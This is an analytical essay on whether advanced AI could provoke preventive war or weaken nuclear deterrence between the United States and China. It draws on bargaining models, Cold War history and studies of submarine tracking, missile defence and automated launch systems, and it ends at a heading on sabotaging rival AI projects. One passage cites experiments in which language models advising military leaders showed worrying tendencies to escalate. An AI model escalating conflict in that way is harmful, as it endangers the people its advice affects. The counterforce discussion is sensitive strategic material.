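If the rising state's chance of winning a war grew from 40 to 80 percent in ten equal steps, its rival would never have reason to attack, however small the losses from fighting, because at each step the rising state could offer enough to make up for the next one. The same rise in a single step would justify an attack. If AI spreads as slowly as Ding found earlier technologies did, it is therefore much less likely to cause a preventive war than if one country pulls ahead within a year or two. But leaders who care little about the future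 (a discount factor of δ = 0.5) would not attack even if the whole shift came at once, because they would be fighting now to prevent later losses that matter little to them.

### What nuclear retaliation changes

The bottom row of the table matters most for nuclear-armed states. Once the rival's chance of winning a later war reaches 50 percent, a larger shift doesn't increase the losses that the declining state will accept. The limit stays at 5 even if the rival is certain to win later, because a state that waits can't lose more than everything in dispute.

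Suppose a government values the loss of its cities to nuclear retaliation at 1,000, which is 200 times the limit of 5 on what it could lose in a war and still gain by attacking. Even if the war did no other harm, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear retaliation were below 0.5 percent. If the conventional fighting added a loss of 3, the chance would have to be below 0.2 percent. No American or Chinese leader could be that confident of avoiding nuclear retaliation after a large attack on the other country's territory.

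An attack would make sense only if leaders believed something that the model leaves out. They might think they could escape retaliation by destroying the rival's nuclear forces in the same attack, or by keeping the attack so small or secret that the rival would not respond with nuclear weapons.

They might also fear something much worse than losing the dispute. In the model, a state that waits can end up with nothing, but it survives. Suppose instead that its leaders see a probability *r* that the rival will use AI to neutralise their nuclear deterrent and then destroy their country, at the same cost of 1,000. Let *q* be the probability that attacking now leads to nuclear war. With the other numbers unchanged, attacking pays if

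6 − 1,000*q* > 1 − 900*r*, which simplifies to *q* < 0.005 + 0.9*r*.

A government that believed it had a 10 percent chance of being destroyed if it waited would accept up to a 9.5 percent risk of nuclear war from a preventive attack. If it expected the attack only to halve the later danger, it would accept about 5 percent. A belief that AI can cancel a nuclear deterrent could therefore undo much of the deterrent's restraining effect, even if the belief were false. Fearon thinks it would be false, and argued in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI.

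### When states have attacked and when they have held back

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and knew the monopoly would end. Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly, or the large advantage that followed it. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

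NSC-68, a secret policy review that President Truman's advisers finished in April 1950, argued against preventive war on practical as well as moral grounds. It concluded that a nuclear attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. President Eisenhower's advisers reconsidered preventive war, and his 1954 national security policy ruled it out.

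China's programme looked like an easier target. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. The following year a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. In September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather allow a test than attack without provocation.

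China had no nuclear weapons when the Americans decided not to attack, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't be the whole explanation. Doubts about whether an attack would work or be worthwhile were a major reason for restraint in both cases. By 1969 China had a small arsenal. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack.

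Israel and the United States have carried out preventive attacks on other countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked, according to a RAND study for the Air Force. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, wrongly believing that it still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In each case the target had no nuclear weapons and far weaker forces than the attacker.

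No state has started a preventive war against a country that already had nuclear weapons. That supports the model, but there are few cases, and none involved a shift in power as large as the one some people expect from AGI. The American officials who dismissed the threat of a Chinese bomb in 1964 might have decided differently if they had expected it to let China disarm the United States.

The attacks also had mixed results. After 1981 Iraq began a larger and better hidden programme to enrich uranium. After the bombing in June 2025, inspectors could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. A government considering an attack on an AI project would have to expect the survivors to rebuild it in secret, with more reason to hurry.

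Rendall and colleagues point to a more worrying precedent, the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which they argue the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive advantage. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, far higher than the risks worth taking in the simple model. The precedent is imperfect, because his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the missiles barely altered the military balance, and Kennedy also worried about American credibility and domestic politics. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike his generals wanted, so the crisis is better evidence that leaders will take nuclear risks in steps they hope to control than that they will start a preventive war outright.

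### What would make an AI war more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) assesses the danger using four variables and three scenarios, and concludes that the probability of war is low. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

Their first variable is the expected shift in power. Leaders face the most pressure to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and the first country to build it to keep its lead. Slow adoption lowers the pressure because a trailing state can hope to catch up. The evidence from late 2026 mostly points to less pressure, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones, though that could change if AI systems began to improve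 themselves.

The case for preventive war also depends on how well an attack would work. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. An AI project gives an attacker no clear deadline, such as the fueling of a reactor under construction, and its owner can copy its most valuable products, which are files and ideas, to another building.

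An attacker would be more likely to succeed if AGI depended on a few enormous data centres, so Burdette and Demelash recommend building dispersed, hardened and redundant ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. These measures would make an attack less useful, though the United States would remain just as threatening to a rival.

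The third variable is the harm to the attacker. For the United States and China, this includes the risk of nuclear retaliation, as well as economic damage on the scale that Bloomberg expects from a war over Taiwan. Attacks short of war would bring less harm, so a government might choose them instead.

The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, because they expect either a war or impossible demands once the rival is stronger. A power shift alone doesn't create this belief. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and British leaders gave way in several disputes because they did not expect the United States to threaten Britain's survival. The United States and China trust each other much less, but Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and extended their trade truce, which suggests that neither thinks war is certain.

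According to Burdette and Demelash, leaders might gamble on preventive war if they thought AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and also thought that force could prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. These conditions are hard to meet together when both states have nuclear weapons, because an attack large enough to stop a national AI programme would probably cause a general war, while a smaller one might fail.

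Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, even though the trailing state has more to fear. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, while a state without it would have to go to war over a forecast. If AGI had also improved the first state's weapons and intelligence, that state might consider an attack less harmful to itself and more likely to succeed. By this reasoning, if the United States develops AGI first, an American attack on China's programme may be more likely than a Chinese attack on the American one. The closest historical equivalent, the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, ended without an attack.

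In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a former Obama administration official called on the US government to consider whether it could use diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force to stop China from reaching AGI first. He wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to begin working out what intelligence would justify such action. Although he proposed only studying these options, Chinese planners who read the report might decide to hide their projects better, which would make those projects harder for American intelligence to assess.

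### Why a promise might not help

The obvious way to avert a preventive war is for the leading state to promise not to abuse its power. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could make such a promise credible. They use "trampling" to mean the American government using AI to threaten its adversaries' survival, which those adversaries would fear most.

An American promise of restraint made today would have to hold after the United States had become much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A president could announce a policy of restraint and stake the country's reputation on it. But American voters might not punish a successor who broke a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States themselves. A financial penalty would also be a poor guarantee, because if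 AI caused explosive growth, a sum that looked enormous in 2026 might be trivial by the time it fell due.

The promise also has to hold after the leaders who made it are replaced or change what they want, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Trump's personal assurances to Xi will mean little once Trump leaves office, and even leaders who stay may want more once they can have it.

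A White House promise that did not cover the companies that build AI might do little to reassure Chinese military writers. Patell and Guest cite research on how these writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. They consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, whereas an American official may see a commercial model as a private product.

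Patell and Guest are still moderately hopeful, because an adversary is unlikely to be sure that AI can give any country decisive military dominance, that the United States is on course to achieve it, and that an American government would use it for conquest. If Chinese leaders put these chances at 30, 50 and 20 percent, each assuming that the ones before it hold, they would see a 3 percent chance of destruction (*r* in the earlier formula) and accept a nuclear risk of up to about 3.2 percent to prevent it. If American restraint cut the chance of conquest from 20 to 5 percent, they would accept only about 1.2 percent. A partly believable promise of restraint could thus reduce the danger without solving the commitment problem, and it would need to last only until China caught up or found another way to protect itself.

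A declining state has alternatives to war. It can build more nuclear weapons, hide them better or look for allies. Some of these alternatives carry their own risks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders.

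### Whether a faster race would be safer

If leaders attack because of what they expect, how much they know about each other's progress matters. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the period before AGI arrives will be the most dangerous, because everyone will know that something important is coming but nobody will be able to tell how close the others are. Governments that can't tell tend to assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the period before AGI.

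Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She imagines systems that could simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. Governments and companies could each run their own system but agree on common tests. Rivals would not need to trust each other's intentions if they forecast roughly the same consequences for a given move.

Her argument requires openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if the designs stay secret. She admits that states have an incentive to conceal their progress, since a state that reveals it while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests that China might see a benefit in secrecy. She proposes to build openness gradually by tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use.

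Rendall and colleagues agree that uncertainty is dangerous. They note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. But they expect racing to make the problem worse, because competitors have more to hide. They also think that rapid progress could frighten a rival by itself, and that a preventive attack would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's best AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

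The weakness in Kreps's case for openness is that openness prevents only wars that start from a misjudgement. It does not solve the commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other. Openness may even make war more likely. Clark infers from the RAND study that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could also give them a reason to attack.

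The model gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the example in which war costs 3, the declining state might be unsure whether the jump from 40 to 80 percent will happen. Attacking is still worth 3, while waiting is worth 3.7 if no shift comes and 1 if it does, so attacking is the better choice once the chance of a shift is above about 26 percent. Leaders who put that chance at 10 percent would wait, but clear proof that the rival was about to pull ahead would lead them to attack.

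Clear proof that the two countries were level would, by contrast, reduce the fear of decline. A government that believed it was three years behind, and then learned that the gap was three months, would have much less reason to panic. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest when the rivals are close and both can see it. American policy aims to pull visibly ahead, which is the situation where the argument is weakest.

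Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would leave time to agree on tests and try out shared forecasts in minor disputes. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period may be as short as Kreps hopes, but governments will have had almost no time to build the openness her argument depends on.

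## Economic power and nuclear deterrence

A government that could escape nuclear retaliation would have much less reason to avoid war with a nuclear-armed rival. AI might help a rich country gain this ability, because economic growth would raise its tax revenue and cheaper engineering would lower the price of satellites, interceptors and precise missiles. Several specialists who have studied the details doubt that any of this would work against a large, well-run nuclear force, but they expect governments to react as if it might.

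### An auction in risk

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side could usually win. The size and quality of a state's army depended on its economy, and a state normally had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's population. A nuclear missile can destroy a city while the defending army is still intact. Fearon therefore likens an intense dispute between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. Even a state that is losing on the battlefield can raise the danger of nuclear war, so the outcome depends heavily on which side cares more about the dispute.

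Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment uses North Korea as his main example of how nuclear weapons protect a weak country from stronger ones. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times as large as North Korea's. North Korea also has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. Now its own weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and American pressure has not stopped it from building more of them. AI could make the American economy ten times larger without removing any of the North Korean missiles that deter an invasion.

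Wealth matters little in nuclear deterrence because the risk a state will accept depends on what it stands to lose. Let *V* be what a state loses by giving way and *C* what it would lose in a nuclear war. It does better to hold out as long as the risk of nuclear war is below *V*/*C*, a ratio that does not include either side's income. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war. If North Korea's leaders put the loss of their regime at 800, they will run a risk of up to 80 percent, while the United States will run a risk of at most 1 percent if removing the regime is worth 10 to it.

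The argument applies to vital interests, such as a regime's survival or control of its main territory. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might win marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Wealth could also matter by lowering *C*. A country that could destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest would have less to lose from nuclear war and could therefore bid higher.

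### Turning growth into weapons

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how an AI lead could produce that advantage. Pimpale argues that disarming a large nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. His main measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles will win the competition. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defence has the advantage.

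Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of about ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending.

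Those accounts also show how much his forecast requires. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have between 31 and 51 percent of their present costs, so their products would be two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, the companies would have to cut another 68 to 80 percent from the remaining costs, which include technicians, materials and components. A tenfold fall is conceivable because Pimpale expects components to become cheaper for the same reasons, and because military equipment carries extra costs for paperwork and security clearances. But it requires savings at nearly every supplier, and the rival must fail to make similar savings, which is unlikely if the rival is China.

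Even with enough money, the attacker would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, hit its fixed silos before they fired, and stop any weapons that survived. Silos are the easiest of these targets to find because satellites can photograph them during construction.

### Submarines

A missile submarine hides in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, which also bends and scatters sound. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

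AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that are inconclusive on their own. Winter-Levy mentions sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up slight wakes on the surface. Pimpale adds satellite lasers that can reach about 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Because a satellite sees a submarine only briefly, he suggests using underwater drones to follow it afterwards.

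Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones can track missile submarines. They are small, run short of power and have trouble communicating under water. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a huge number of sensors and advances in batteries and electronics that better software alone would not provide. A country can also protect its submarines by playing recordings of their engines through underwater loudspeakers, jamming the sensors or keeping its fleet in protected waters near home. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

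An attacker also needs to find every submarine at once, because one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a state has ten at sea and its enemy has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 60 percent. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99 percent still leaves almost a 10 percent chance that at least one survives. These odds protect Britain less, because it relies entirely on submarines and usually has one or two on patrol.

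Cold War history partly supports Pimpale. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Although the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

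### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. These launchers are probably more vulnerable to AI than submarines are. American satellites and aircraft already collect more images than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of examples for training software to recognize them.

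A launcher that has been found can still move before a weapon arrives. A truck that can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile. Pimpale points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would shrink the area to about 310 square kilometres. If the truck drove at 90 kilometres an hour, the area would more than double in either case. The real areas are smaller because the truck has to follow roads.

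An attacker that could not follow each truck continuously would have to bombard the whole area with powerful nuclear warheads. This also weakens Pimpale's argument that very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, and so might make leaders more willing to strike. Accuracy helps much less against a truck that could be anywhere in 310 square kilometres than against a silo.

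The state that owns the launchers can cheaply make them harder to find by building decoys, covering roads with netting and moving the launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites, though this would be highly provocative. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani emphasise that most of these measures do not require advanced AI.

### Missile defence

President Trump announced the "Golden Dome" missile shield in January 2025, and SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. The United States could afford this, since its biggest technology companies would spend more than that on computing clusters in two years at their present rate. For Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, the same sum would be more than half of its annual output. Winter-Levy mentions a higher figure, about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North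 Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

The two targets differ partly in the number of warheads involved. A shield that stopped 95 percent of incoming warheads would let through one of 20, but 50 of 1,000. It would also have to tell warheads from decoys in less than half an hour. Suppose an interceptor costs $100,000, as in Pimpale's example, and a $1 million missile releases ten convincing decoys with its warhead. The defender then needs 11 interceptors, which cost $1.1 million, and loses its cost advantage. Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem by hitting missiles before they release anything, but at any moment most would be over the wrong part of the Earth, so Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of them.

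AI could predict missile paths better and learn to recognise decoys. But it would need reliable data on enemy decoys, and rivals can change the decoys or put misleading behaviour into their missile tests.

A rival can also develop weapons that bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a bomb to a coastal city. Fearon thinks American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to Russia's decision to develop it. A state facing a perfect missile defence might even smuggle bombs into the other country in advance. Fearon doubts this would be impossible, since huge quantities of drugs cross borders despite great efforts to stop them. Such methods might preserve deterrence, but hiding a nuclear bomb in a foreign city would risk accidents and theft.

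### Command networks

An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate. The American system for warning, decision and communication has more than 150 parts, some of them old and many connected to computers. AI has become good at finding software flaws, which makes this kind of attack the hardest part of the problem to assess from public information.

A cyberattack on a nuclear command network would still be risky. The attacker could not rehearse it on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might take an intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. Disabling communications would probably give the attacker only a few hours or days, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Fearon suggests isolating command networks more strictly from other networks and protecting radio orders with random codes on paper.

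Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Perimeter system ("dead hand") was also meant to allow retaliation if the leaders were cut off.

### What computers may be unable to do

In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, Edward Geist of RAND makes the stronger claim that some of the problems in a disarming strike may be computationally intractable. Even an extremely powerful computer could not solve such problems in any useful time.

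The main difficulty is sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many instruments into one picture. If two satellites each see ten trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in one image with those in the other. With twenty trucks, there are about 2.4 billion billion. Existing methods can match two images without checking every combination, but no known method quickly guarantees the best match across many sensors and times. The defender can keep adding decoys to make the problem harder, and can use AI to design the deception.

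Computers often find good approximate answers to problems of this kind, so AI might find most of a rival's launchers even if the problem is intractable. Intractability is a better argument that AI could not find all of them with certainty, which a disarming strike requires. Winter-Levy calls the technical problems very hard but says he might not go as far as Geist.

Fearon's own argument depends less on computing. Some information does not exist in any form that AI could collect. If a commander chooses a hiding place by tossing a coin in a closed room, no amount of intelligence gathering will reveal the choice beforehand. A strike would also depend on thousands of machines and people working correctly in an untested operation. An AI system might estimate a 99 percent chance of success, but the president would have no record of similar strikes to check that figure against.

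### How deterrence could still weaken

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three routes by which AI could undermine nuclear deterrence without any perfect weapon.

Autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small drones, could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and could attack command posts or nuclear weapons very quickly. Ukraine did something similar in June 2025, when it used drones smuggled into Russia to hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which shows that leaders can tolerate some losses to their nuclear forces. But Ukraine attacked only part of one branch of Russia's nuclear forces and had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A similar American attack would look much more like the start of a disarming strike.

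AI could also make it easier to locate nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression of such an ability might lead states to treat more ambiguous signs as an attack. Their third route is AI advice to military leaders, which could shorten decisions and introduce errors. They cite experiments in which language models showed worrying tendencies to escalate, though they accept that better systems might make decisions more rational. For now, AI seems to have a modest role in nuclear command. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

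These routes become more dangerous if AI improves faster than nuclear forces can adapt. In their 2025 article for Foreign Affairs and the later podcast, Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that deterrence will probably survive, but they make an exception for very rapid progress. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have years to respond, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at interpreting the images it already collected. New software can be ready overnight, while a submarine takes years to build. The military would still need time to test the software and change its plans, so the advantage might disappear before anyone dared to use it.

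Specialists also disagree about how useful a partly successful strike would be. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the United States. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to limit damage makes its threats more believable.

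The auction formula suggests that each view fits different disputes. In the North Korean example, the United States would have to cut its expected losses by almost 99 percent, from 1,000 to 12.5, before it would accept the same 80 percent risk as the regime. Suppose instead that a defeat over Taiwan would mean a loss of 200 for China and 100 for the United States. With nuclear losses of 1,000 each, China would accept a 20 percent risk and the United States 10 percent. Halving the expected American losses would raise the American figure to 20 percent too. Partial protection bought with an economic advantage might therefore do little to help an invader, but give the richer side leverage where the stakes are close. It would also make that side more willing to take nuclear risks.

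### Why fear is enough to start an arms race

Military planners cannot wait for proof that a disarming strike is possible, because silos and submarines take years to build. They have to guess what a rival will be able to do in 10 or 20 years, and if they underestimate it, their country might not survive.

Small changes in planners' guesses about how many warheads would get through can lead to large changes in arsenals. Suppose Chinese planners want to be sure that 50 warheads would reach the United States after an American first strike. If they expect 10 percent of their warheads to survive the strike and get past the defences, they need 500. If better American sensors make them fear that only 5 percent would get through, they need 1,000, even if the true figure is still 10 percent. American planners then see 500 extra warheads and may ask for more missiles to aim at them, which gives the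 Chinese planners another reason to worry.

This is a security dilemma, and it can arise even if Geist is right about computers. Winter-Levy says the measures that preserve deterrence are themselves a form of arms racing, and some raise the risk of accidents. For example, trucks that drive faster crash more often. A state that fears losing its communications may let junior commanders launch without orders from the top. It may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion.

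Precise conventional weapons add to the problem because a state could use them without breaking the long tradition against using nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, warns that such technologies may achieve effects once possible only with nuclear weapons and so encourage states to strike first. It adds that rivals may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance.

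### Arsenals and plans in 2026

Nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda. About 4,012 of these were on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. The American figure below comes from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, and dates from October 2025. The Indian and Pakistani figures are SIPRI estimates reported in Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026).

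| State | Usable warheads | Plans and recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Replacing Soviet-era missiles; may put more warheads on each |
| United States | about 3,700 | New land-based missile, submarine and bomber; may deploy more warheads |
| China | about 620 | Up from about 600 a year earlier and still growing |
| India | about 190 | Building missiles that can reach all of China |
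| Pakistan | about 170 | Developing new missiles and making more nuclear material |
| North Korea | about 60 | Has material for at least 30 more |

These figures leave about 600 warheads for France, Britain and Israel together.

The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to replace it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up. Both sides can now load more warheads onto their existing missiles, and each has lost the official data that the treaty provided about the other.

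China's build-up is the fastest. By late 2025 it had put more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, according to the US Department of Defense. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more land-based launchers for long-range missiles than either Russia or the United States. It keeps most of its warheads in storage, but it may have deployed up to 34 and is developing an early-warning system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it could have around 1,500 warheads by 2035. SIPRI notes that even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

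In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and said France would stop publishing the total. He wants French weapons to help protect other European countries. In 2021 Britain had raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing its numbers.

AI has little to do with most of these decisions. China was building its new silos before ChatGPT appeared, and Macron was responding to Europe's doubts about Russia and the United States. Perry World House says that China's motives remain uncertain. Better American sensors and missile defences could be among them, but no public evidence separates the effect of AI from older worries about these systems. AI could still make the arms race harder to stop.

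A race among three states is also harder to settle than one between two. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers of warheads. But if the United States and either Russia or China each wanted as many as its two rivals combined, both could be satisfied only if the third state had none. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes the new three-way order as more volatile than the old one.

The American programme also shows how long it takes for spending to produce weapons. The new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over budget, and the new missile submarine is about 17 months late. If AI improves engineering as much as Pimpale expects, projects like these should be among the first to show it.

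### States that fall behind

Nuclear weapons appeal to poorer states because they cost much less than matching a rich rival's army. If AI widens the economic gap, these states may rely on them more and threaten to use them earlier in a war, as NATO did during the Cold War.

Horowitz argues that the danger depends on how secure a state feels. A state confident in its second-strike force has little reason to take risks with AI, but one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first hours of a war may give junior officers launch authority or let machines make more of the decision. Faster conventional warfare would strengthen both fears.

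Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, but its economy is struggling to renew it. The Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and another test failed in 2025. Kristensen and Korda blame Western sanctions, poor work by the arms industry and competition for resources from the war in Ukraine. Russia has nevertheless tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres. Russia's many warheads and varied delivery systems should protect it from a disarming strike for a long time. Its conventional forces are less secure, so AI is more likely to increase Russia's reliance on nuclear threats than to make it fear sudden disarmament.

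Russia also inherited the Soviet Perimeter system. Accounts of it differ, but most agree that if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected post. A fully automatic version would remove those officers, leaving no one to recognise a false alarm. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged that a warning system's report of incoming American missiles was false.

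A state might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent as well as to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective, using more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some read that a person controlled the weapons, others that a computer would launch them. Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of parliament were nine points more willing to back down when they faced it, although on average they did not find it more believable.

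The survey effects are modest, and respondents know they face no real consequences. A real government would also have to convince its enemy that the automated system existed, without revealing enough for the enemy to disable it. Leaders usually dislike giving up control over war, and an AI warning system would have to learn from simulated nuclear attacks because there are no real ones to study. A government is therefore most likely to find automation tempting if it is already losing a war or distrusts its own officers.

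India is richer than Pakistan and has a much larger army. Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it has developed short-range nuclear missiles to stop an Indian invasion. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though SIPRI says both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Better Indian sensors could lead Pakistan's commanders to act sooner in another conflict, especially if they couldn't tell whether India was targeting their aircraft or their nuclear weapons. India depends on foreign AI chips, so it may not gain such sensors quickly.

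The rivalry between the United States and China could also affect Pakistan indirectly. If American sensors and missile defences lead China to build more weapons, India will have a reason to do the same, because its newest missiles are aimed mainly at China. Pakistan might then expand its own arsenal in response to India's.

North Korea is both Fearon's best example and the state that AI would threaten most. It has about 60 warheads, few ways to hide them at sea, and so few missiles that Golden Dome might stop most of those that survived a first strike. Even without nuclear retaliation, its artillery and conventional missiles could do terrible damage to Seoul in response to an invasion. But its leaders still have good reason to fear an attack on themselves. A 2022 law orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system, and nobody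 outside North Korea knows how its forces would carry out that order. An American AI system that became very good at finding Kim Jong Un could therefore make a nuclear launch more likely, even if the United States never intended to attack him.

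## Sabotage of a rival's AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to disrupt it rather than build more nuclear weapons or go to war. Governments have done this to nuclear programmes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, and Iran did not respond with open war. Some strategists think the threat of similar attacks on AI projects could keep the peace between the United States and China, while their critics think it could start a war.

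### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

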